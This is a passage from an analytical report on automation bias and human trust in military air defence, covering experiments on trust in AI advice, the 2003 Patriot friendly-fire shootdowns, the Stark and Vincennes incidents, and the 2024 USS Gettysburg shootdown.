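
Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Novices distrust AI, people with some background trust it too readily, and experts know when to question it. If this is right, a short introductory course could make soldiers more likely to accept an AI's mistakes.

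The evidence for the novices and the middle group is stronger than the evidence for the experts. The published model for the combined index implies approximately

ln(s / (1 − s)) = −1.39 + 1.289B − 1.547B²,

where s is the chance of changing an answer and B is the index, from 0 to 1. The chance peaks at about 25 per cent when B is 0.42, and falls to 16 per cent when B is 1. But no participant scored above 0.9, where the formula gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for novices. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the expert end of the curve rests on few people.

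Changing an answer is also not necessarily automation bias, since the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Under the reliance rule given earlier, a person who is guessing should follow an adviser that has apparently passed extensive tests. Participants who did well in practice changed their answers less often, which is also sensible.

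Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can fairly stand in for military personnel in this study because fairly junior people would do the task and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from civilians. But a trained crew knows its own aircraft, has radar and radio as well as a picture, and has often seen its equipment fail. The study is better evidence about a recruit with an unfamiliar tool than about an experienced air defence operator.

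### West Point cadets on the same task

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested that assumption with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians.

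In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the civilians. Those percentages are of all such rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

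Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 45.1 per cent, and interpret this as equal aversion to algorithms. This interpretation is doubtful because the cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), and the advice was right in about half of them. If all 229 rejections were of correct advice, the cadets would have turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the algorithm and needed no change.

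Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice, but say they cannot prove it. The comparison is also weaker because the civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots became common. Neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who followed bad advice in the adjusted analysis, so general knowledge of AI probably does not explain the gap between cadets and civilians, unless its effect is nonlinear, as in the earlier study.

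The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when its testing was unfinished (4.6 per cent), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. However, the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right than the other, so the cadets were responding to a label. In service, a system's test certificate may similarly be a poor guide to its accuracy if the enemy has changed tactics since the test.

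### How far the answers predict behaviour

The West Point results are one reason for caution about surveys that only collect opinions. The cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on a scale of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59), yet followed bad advice less than half as often. Trust scores did not predict who followed it, just as Army aviators' reported trust did not predict their use of automation in a simulator. In the nine-country study, however, people with more trust in AI changed their answers more often, so attitudes may still predict behavior among people with little skill at the task.

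People can also say they distrust a machine and then rely on it too much. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, a War on the Rocks article by John Christianson, Di Cooke and Courtney Stiles Herdt, gives civilian examples. It cites a survey in which 82 per cent of Americans were at least as wary of AI as excited about it, yet some drivers have fallen asleep while their car's driver assistance was on. An officer who tells a researcher that he would never let software choose a target may let it when thirty drones are approaching, because the alternative is worse than he imagined.

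Lushenko concedes that his survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. It also removes much of the uncertainty, because the officers read how many civilians the system had killed and how many soldiers it had saved. Trust, in Lee and See's sense, concerns an outcome that a person cannot yet know. The officers' ratings may therefore show which outcomes they find acceptable, which is useful to know but is little evidence of whether they could tell a reliable system from an unreliable one. Some of the survey's random combinations were also odd, such as a communications relay that causes civilian deaths.

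War-college students are also unlikely to operate these machines. Their opinions matter more for decisions about buying and deploying them, which officers make slowly and with written evidence, much as they answer a survey. Even then, officers can approve systems they do not trust, which Lushenko (2023) calls a serious problem in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. An officer may do so because of an order, or because the alternatives would put more soldiers at risk.

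Galliott and Wyatt argue that if a platoon's lieutenant does not want to deploy with an armed robot, the soldiers are unlikely to trust it either and may leave it behind. Their survey of cadets did not follow the respondents into their first commands, so it could not test this claim. To test it, researchers could ask lieutenants to rate a robot from a written description, give the robot to their platoons for a month of exercises, and record how often each platoon takes it out and whether its soldiers notice planted errors.

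## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot air defence missiles accepted wrong labels from their computers and shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and fired on it. Several inquiries followed, along with years of research by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s.

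### How a Patriot battery works

A Patriot battery consists mainly of a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes the inside of the station, which he saw as a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion. Two soldiers sit side by side, each watching a radar screen. The tactical control officer makes the decisions, while an assistant uses a joystick to "hook" a track and start identifying it.

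The computer classifies each track by comparing its flight profile with stored criteria for different kinds of threat, and by checking whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) request. IFF Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code and Mode 4 an encrypted one. A correct reply identifies a friend, but no reply can mean that the object is an enemy, that its transponder is broken, or that the battery lacks the codes. The battery reports to a battalion command post, and an Air Force authority above the battalion normally gives permission to fire.

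According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives the crew few chances to influence what the computer does.

The Army adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Mistakes were more tolerable there than in the lower airspace that Patriot shares with friendly aircraft. The Army therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode when it fielded Patriot in 1984. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to handle each engagement manually.

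A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second. If a crew first sees it 60 kilometres away and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to meet it, the crew has at most 40 seconds to notice the track, check it and decide. Hawley writes that the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the Gulf War that it began to rely on the automatic mode without good reason.

The Defense Science Board (2005), whose task force reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq, counted up to 40 American firing units and 22 from four other countries. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

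### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot missile shot it down. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the loss. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track and got no identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The pilot and navigator were killed instantly.

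The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

IFF failed on both sides. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground staff had found the Tornado's Mode 4 working before engine start, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any request during the mission. The battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled both modes.

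The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider airspace picture. The board thought a better view would probably have helped them recognise the track as a friendly aircraft without working IFF.

It also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms.

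American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence, because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board counted the rules among the causes, though it did not dispute that the crew had followed them.

The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group, emphasises that the Tornado was descending much more steeply than in a normal landing, but the board found that the crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. Both accounts can be true, because the people who wrote the procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

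According to Riggs, Echo Battery, a Patriot unit that was then moving into Iraq and shot down an American jet ten days later, first heard that the dead airmen were at fault. Some news reports said the airmen had failed to switch on their IFF, a claim the board later rejected. A Patriot crew that believed the claim would have learned that aircrews make mistakes and missed the more useful lesson that the computer makes them too.

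### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

A day or two after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot looking for Iraqi air defences noticed that a ground radar was tracking his aircraft. He fired an anti-radiation missile at it and hit a Patriot radar. StrategyPage (2003) reports that the missile damaged the radar and that the crew were unharmed because they had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire, leaving the system in automatic mode.

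This time the pilot made the classification error. Radars can use IFF to identify friendly aircraft, but pilots cannot use it to identify friendly radars. The pilots had little other information. One said afterwards that they had "no idea where the Patriots were" and that the batteries regularly locked on to them. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who found that allied aircrews became noticeably more stressed whenever they flew within range of a Patriot.

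According to StrategyPage, the unattended Patriot did not shoot back, apparently because it had picked up the F-16's IFF signal and recognised the aircraft. If this account is right, working IFF let the automatic mode behave correctly with nobody at the controls, a day or two after an IFF failure had led a crew at the controls to kill two airmen. A single short report is weak support for the comparison.

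### The Navy Hornet

After the Tornado's loss, some commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which stopped them from firing.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala, in central Iraq. According to Central Command's findings, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also mistook the jet for a missile and decided that the missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports.

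Hawley writes that the tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But he either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. In Central Command's summary, according to the Post, the command post instead ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs's sources support Hawley's account that an order to ready the launchers led to an automatic launch.

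Riggs's sources also say that the screen in Echo Battery's control station showed a ballistic missile, launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery itself. Pressing a tab would have brought up more data, including the track's speed, but the Patriots launched before anyone could check it. UPI (2003) reports that the Navy believed two Patriots had hit the jet one after the other, a standard way of ensuring a kill.

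Hawley attributes the ballistic missile label to a false track caused by radar interference. No missile existed, but the interceptor's own seeker searched for a target and found the Hornet, which helps explain why the crews thought they had succeeded. IFF may also have been useless, because a false track has no transponder to reply.

Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, explains how two Patriot radars could create such a track. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. If it picks up the echo of another radar's pulse from the same aircraft, it will place the aircraft at the wrong distance. The error is

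(c·dt + dR) / 2,

where c is the speed of light, dt is the time between the two radars' pulses and dR is the difference between the aircraft's distances from them. A delay of 10 microseconds alone moves the target by 1.5 kilometres. If the delay grew by that much every second, an ordinary jet would seem to have a companion travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second, about as fast as a ballistic missile. Postol, a physicist at MIT, called his explanation a guess.

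If he was right, the agreement between the two batteries was weak evidence, because the presence of both radars had helped create the false track. The crews seemed to have the kind of confirmation an operator should want, but it was not independent.

About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screen began showing the other Hornet in White's flight as a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, the battery had orders to launch, but it was further from the front, and its officers had time to study the flight data and held their fire. The next day Echo Battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

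Riggs had left Echo Battery by then, and he does not name his sources for these events. None of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, so it is hard to check what the operators saw on their screens.

### What the American inquiries found

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and its task force judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims success in all nine.

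American Patriot units fired on eleven targets, two of which were friendly, an error rate of 18 per cent. The error rate differed between the system's labels. Nine of the ten targets labelled ballistic missiles were real missiles, while the only one labelled an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. Eleven shots are too few to establish the error rate for either label. Still, the system's success against real missiles did not justify trusting every label equally.

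Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, while the enemy launched nine missiles. The task force put the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even an accurate computer will produce many false alarms. With some 60 firing units, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, the two shootdowns would amount to one fatal error per million. No realistic improvement in classification would eliminate errors that rare, so the task force wanted protection that did not depend on classification, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

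The task force also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The task force said that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. It recommended giving operators more control, but it also expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would leave operators less time to use that control.

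### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the shootdowns. In an email he described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He worried about what he called "unwarranted trust in automation" and a lack of vigilance.

Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train. He describes the findings in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), where he faults the designers for "undisciplined automation", which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. The crews then relied on the computer uncritically, but he does not put most of the blame on them, because they had done what the Army trained them to do.

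An Army board of inquiry had also criticised the training for emphasising drills over critical thinking. A crew drilled to carry out a fixed sequence quickly will do well as long as the computer is right. Hawley argues that such a crew is as brittle as the software, since neither can cope with an unusual case. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if an operator has the authority to stop it.

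Hawley also points to the out-of-the-loop problem and to how badly people monitor automation, but these only partly explain the 2003 events. Both crews were watching their screens when the false labels appeared, and they committed errors of commission by acting on them. A more alert crew might have followed the wrong label faster. Training crews to question the label would address this problem better than training them to stay vigilant.

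Hawley had warned about these dangers in a 1992 paper on the human side of automation in air defence. After the shootdowns, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. His explanation is therefore less likely to be a product of hindsight, although he did not publish the paper until 2005. His team did not run an experiment, and he was judging a system whose risks he had long argued about with the Army. Like other accident inquiries, his cannot show how often the same trust was justified.

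### What changed and what did not

The Army and Air Force retreated from automatic operation in stages. The first step, putting launchers on standby, led to the loss of the Hornet. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved the specific shot. There is rarely time for such approval against a ballistic missile, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

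The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. With it on, the system cannot fire until an operator explicitly agrees, so returning a launcher to ready no longer amounts to an order to shoot. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. The Army also added more oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. Crews now train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications.

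After the shootdowns, Hawley's team showed Patriot units training based on repeated practice with difficult cases, and the participants responded well. Units acquired some of the equipment for it but did not adopt the method. The Army also did not lengthen training substantially, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient, although Hawley says even competence takes several years to reach. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews faced situations they had not trained for.

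American rules had long required "positive human control" over such systems. Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the phrase, a problem it shares with the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09. In practice, he writes, positive human control could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the control station.

### The case against the acquisition process

In *Machine Failing* (Texas National Security Review), Ding (2024) begins his account decades before the shootdowns. He argues that the US military usually buys software in a fixed sequence, from requirements through design and development to testing, which engineers call the waterfall model. Soldiers first use the system near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. They may then get confusing controls and unforeseen dangers, or known faults that would cost too much to correct.

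Ding cites the 1991 attack on an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A Patriot failed to stop an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 soldiers, because a timing error had built up during long continuous use. Technical specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The example supports his argument well, since the crew could not have corrected the clock by being more vigilant or trusting the system less.

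Ding's best evidence about 2003 is that operational testing had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet the Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in operators' training. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

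The rest of the evidence is less clear. Ding blames the Patriot's IFF technology, but the British board found that the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working and the Tornado's was not. The missing Mode 1 codes may have resulted from poor communications. Ding also relies heavily on Hawley, who holds trainers and unit commanders responsible for the underlying problems, as well as software engineers. The Army also added Weapon Safe after the Patriot had been in service for about twenty years, so late changes were possible under enough pressure.

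The two explanations can both be right, because overtrust describes how the crews behaved and the acquisition process helps explain why the system did not deserve their trust. They differ on whether better crews could have prevented the shootdowns. Ding thinks this is unlikely, because operators had too little time and information to override the computer. But the British board found that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, which counts against his view in that case. His argument fits the Hornet better, because the system fired when its launchers became ready, before Echo Battery's crew could check the track.

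### What a well-calibrated crew could have done

The Tornado's crew might have lived if the Patriot crew had used more of their minute. Suppose that p is the chance that the track is a real missile, k the chance that a friendly aircraft gives itself away while the crew waits, and a the extra chance that a real missile gets through because of the delay. If F is the harm of killing a friendly aircrew and M the harm of being hit, waiting is better when

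(1 − p)kF > paM.

Suppose p is 0.5, k is 0.8 and a is 0.1, which are invented values. The crew should then wait unless a hit on the battery would be more than eight times as bad as killing the aircrew. During a missile raid, when p might be 0.95, they should wait only if killing the aircrew would be at least 2.4 times as bad as a hit on the battery. Patriot crews had learned a single habit, firing early, which suits a raid much better than a night when friendly aircraft are returning.

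To estimate p, the crew would have needed to know that Iraq was unlikely to be firing anti-radiation missiles, that the computer sometimes confused them with aircraft, and how often friendly IFF failed. If one friendly aircraft in a hundred does not reply, silence raises the odds that an aircraft is a threat a hundredfold, but if one in ten does not, it raises them only tenfold. The Army had most of this information but had not taught it to the crew, so they could hardly have calibrated their trust by themselves.

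In that minute the crew could also have called the neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to headquarters, though no one can say whether an answer would have come back in time. They could have waited for the computer to reclassify the track without using a radio, but that would have taken nerve, because the screen showed a missile heading for them.

The crews had less room for judgement in the Hornet shootdown. The symbol was convincing, two batteries and the command post agreed, and the predicted impact was seconds away. Checking the speed might not have exposed the error, because a false track can also have a false speed. Still, Alpha Battery's officers evidently saw something in the data that made them wait. The tactical director had a better chance to prevent the shootdown. If he had remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode, he could have had them switch to semi-automatic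 before readying their launchers. Even then, the same corroboration might have persuaded him to approve the shot.

He could also have tried to abort the interceptors in flight. The Army's board recommended a reprimand because he had not done so, a judgment Hawley attributes to hindsight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. An operator who believes a missile is about to hit his soldiers has no reason to abort the interceptor, and this operator's screen did not show the information that would have changed his mind.

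Echo Battery was probably right to refuse to fire at fifteen tracks the next day, but it refused because a fatal mistake had led its crew to distrust the whole system. If one of the fifteen had been a real missile, the battery would have let it through. Hawley notes that, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came, so the crews never found out what harm their new caution might have done.

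## Naval air defence crews and their automated systems

US Navy crews have about as little time as Patriot crews to tell missiles from returning friendly aircraft, and their main air defence system, Aegis, can also fire without operator action. In the Navy's two best-known failures before 2024, however, the crews had not relied too much on automation. One crew had left an automatic gun on standby, and the other had misreported correct data.

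### What Aegis may do alone

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Watchstanders (sailors on duty at a particular post) operate it from consoles in the combat information centre and report what they see to the captain or the officer the captain has put in charge.

Naval air defence crews have little time to respond to a low-flying missile because the curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. A radar h₁ metres above the sea can detect an object at h₂ metres out to roughly 4.1(√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. If the radar is 15 metres up and the missile flies at 5 metres, the crew can first detect it about 25 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in 83 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, or 28 seconds at 900 metres a second.

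A captain decides how much of the work to automate by having the crew activate "doctrines", sets of rules that the computer applies to tracks meeting stated conditions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares these doctrines with Patriot's modes. The table adds the nearest levels on Sheridan's scale for the two ways of firing.

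| What the computer does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Displays the track; the operator identifies it | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies the track | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines | Automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats for the operator to engage (level 4 or 5) | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Fires unless the operator stops it (level 6) | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

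Aegis and Patriot differ most in identification. Patriot's automatic identification is either on or off, while Aegis has three doctrines that a crew can switch on or off separately, giving eight combinations. The IFF doctrine sends identification requests to aircraft in a chosen area, the Identification doctrine labels tracks by their location, speed, course and IFF reply, and the Drop-Track doctrine removes tracks that look like clutter. A captain could, for example, automate the IFF requests and leave the labelling to people.

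The conditions for automatic fire matter as much as the doctrine. Suppose a captain allows Auto-Special to fire only at objects that are below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres a second and heading for the ship. A sea-skimming missile meets all three conditions. A climbing airliner is too high, and a friendly jet about to land on a carrier is too slow. The captain has to choose the conditions before the attack, based on a forecast of what the enemy will fire and how friendly pilots will fly.

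### Stark and Vincennes

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, a frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Stark did not have Aegis. It did carry a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew had left it on standby.

That was disuse, since the crew had switched off a machine that might have helped, but there is little sign that they distrusted it. Iraqi aircraft often flew over the Gulf to attack tankers, the United States did not treat Iraq as an enemy, and the crew did not expect an attack. The Navy's inquiry blamed the captain and his watch team for failing to prepare the ship to defend itself. Even if it had been on, the gun might not have stopped the missiles. It stood near the stern and they struck the port side towards the bow, so the ship might have had to turn before the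 gun could fire at them.

The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite error. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe a crew under pressure, who were fighting Iranian boats, had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew what had happened to the Stark. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

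The crew, rather than Aegis, assigned the track's identity. The system's recordings contained evidence that the aircraft was civilian, including a civilian IFF code and a steady climb. One sailor also reported a military IFF code, which the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at the Iranian airfield.

These findings are strong evidence of misreading, because investigators could compare the sailors' accounts with the computer's stored data. They also support the complaint that the display made changes in altitude hard to see. The large screens at the front of the room did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it as a number on a small console and compare successive numbers to tell a climb from a dive. Someone who glanced at "11,000" once and then heard a colleague call out that the aircraft was descending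 could not tell from that one reading whether the call was right. Fogarty recommended improving how the displays presented altitude.

The evidence for disuse is weaker. Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation, but that would mean the crew saw the computer's answer and preferred their own. A crew that took in the wrong number did not do that. The men seem to have expected an attack and heard the reports that fitted that expectation.

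The Navy then paid for a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its prototype display plotted each track's height and speed over time, which made a climb easy to see, and listed the evidence for and against the track being hostile. In simulator trials with experienced officers, teams using the prototype identified critical contacts earlier and asked fewer questions about what was happening. The programme also trained teams to pass on information unprompted and to correct each other's mistakes. Similar coordination training later helped teams overcome the failures of a simulated drone agent.

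Such a display addresses the failure on the Vincennes, where the crew misread good data. It would help much less if the evidence of a track's identity never reached the screen.

### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group that was attacking ships there. The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out.

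TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the airmen's account from the report. The pilot of the first jet saw the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then it turned towards him, and he and his weapon systems officer ejected before it hit. The second jet's pilot lit the afterburners and put a hand on the ejection handle, but waited a moment because the second missile's motor had burned out. That missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and shook it. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

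Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly. Link 16, a radio network over which ships and aircraft share tracks and report their own positions, had been cutting out for weeks. That evening it failed for about three hours, but it was working again more than two hours before the shots. The cruiser's IFF equipment also failed on and off. Watchstanders told investigators that it sometimes displayed old replies, or didn't display replies in the newest encrypted mode at all. The ship's sailors knew of these faults, but the watchstanders on duty during the shootdown did not know that IFF was not working. The Washington Times (2025) explains that the watch had changed while the jets were on their way back.

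Other sources of information were also weak. TWZ reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its own helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Houthis had answered that evening's American strikes sooner than expected, and the strike group had reassigned some of its strike jets to air defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as aircraft landed. Sailors on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier, and the two jets were labelled "unknown".

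The ship and the air wing had also practised little together. Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence, yet it had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strikes. An officer complained to investigators that their joint training before deployment had lasted two days, with no time to repeat anything that failed.

According to Air Force Times, after the launch the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had called a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet, but it would have protected the third.

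Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their verdict that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information he had. They found that he had low situation awareness and his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also names a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake. The Navy had relieved the captain of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

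A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected types of ship other than cruisers. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown and has started 15 training initiatives. The money covers more than the IFF fault, and the Navy has published no test showing that crews now notice such failures sooner.

### Trust in the display or ignorance of its faults

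The investigation contains evidence for both explanations. Breaking Defense reports that investigators found sailors throughout the chain of command relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Air Force Times quotes a finding of "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

Ignorance alone could have been enough. Suppose that one track in eleven is hostile, that hostile objects never reply to IFF, and that one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to reply to a ship whose equipment works. Let b be the chance, in the operator's mind, that the ship's own IFF is down. Silence then multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by

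1 / (b + 0.01(1 − b)).

| Operator's estimate that the ship's IFF is down | Silence multiplies the odds by | Chance that a silent track is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 91% |
| 5% | 17 | 63% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 32% |
| 100% | 1 | 9% |

An operator who wrongly believes that the equipment is sound will estimate a 9 per cent chance as 91 per cent, even if every step of the reasoning is correct, so the error is not a sign of gullibility. In the table, even a one-in-five suspicion that the equipment is faulty cuts that estimate to about a third. A single sentence at the change of watch could have raised that suspicion.

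Overtrust better describes the people who had reason to doubt the equipment. Sailors who had watched the IFF fail repeatedly during the deployment should have kept b well above zero, and investigators concluded that the captain could have understood and reduced the problem. In Lee and See's terms, trust on the ship had poor resolution, because it did not fall when the equipment got worse. The published pages do not show how much the captain knew when he gave the order, so it is unclear whether he overtrusted the system.

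The distinction affects the remedy, because training sailors to be sceptical does little for a watch team that has never heard of the fault. The team needs a fault report at every handover, and a display that shows whether an aircraft failed to reply or the ship's equipment failed to interrogate it. It could do this by showing how long ago the equipment last received a good reply from an aircraft the crew knew to be friendly. A gap of forty minutes while a carrier was landing jets would probably lead someone to question the equipment.

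### The Army and the Navy compared

Kahn and colleagues use Aegis and Patriot to argue that an organisation's policies can create or limit automation bias. They point to the Army's training and to guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. They write that the Navy preferred human decisions. It assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. The Navy also warned them in its training material that equipment fails.

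The main document cited is a 1991 Navy training manual. It is weak evidence about the Vincennes crew, who shot down Iran Air Flight 655 three years earlier, and the Navy may have written the manual's warnings in response to the shootdown. The manual also shows what the Navy taught, which may differ from what crews did.

The manual anticipates the Gettysburg problem. It warns sailors that IFF may be malfunctioning and tells them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. But if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor who followed this advice under missile attack would treat a silent contact as hostile, even after reading that the equipment might be broken.

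The brief appeared in November 2024, a month before Gettysburg fired, so the shootdown tests it on a later case. The brief correctly warned that accidents remain possible under either approach, especially when crews are under stress. Its contrast between an Army biased towards the system and a Navy biased towards the human fits the case less well. A Navy captain decided to fire, with a full team around him, and investigators still found overreliance on technology.

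Putting more people on a decision helps only if they can make different mistakes. Suppose five sailors each have an even chance of catching a wrong identification. If they work independently, about 3 per cent of errors get past all five. Now suppose that in three cases out of ten a hidden fault gives all five the same false picture. The share that gets through is

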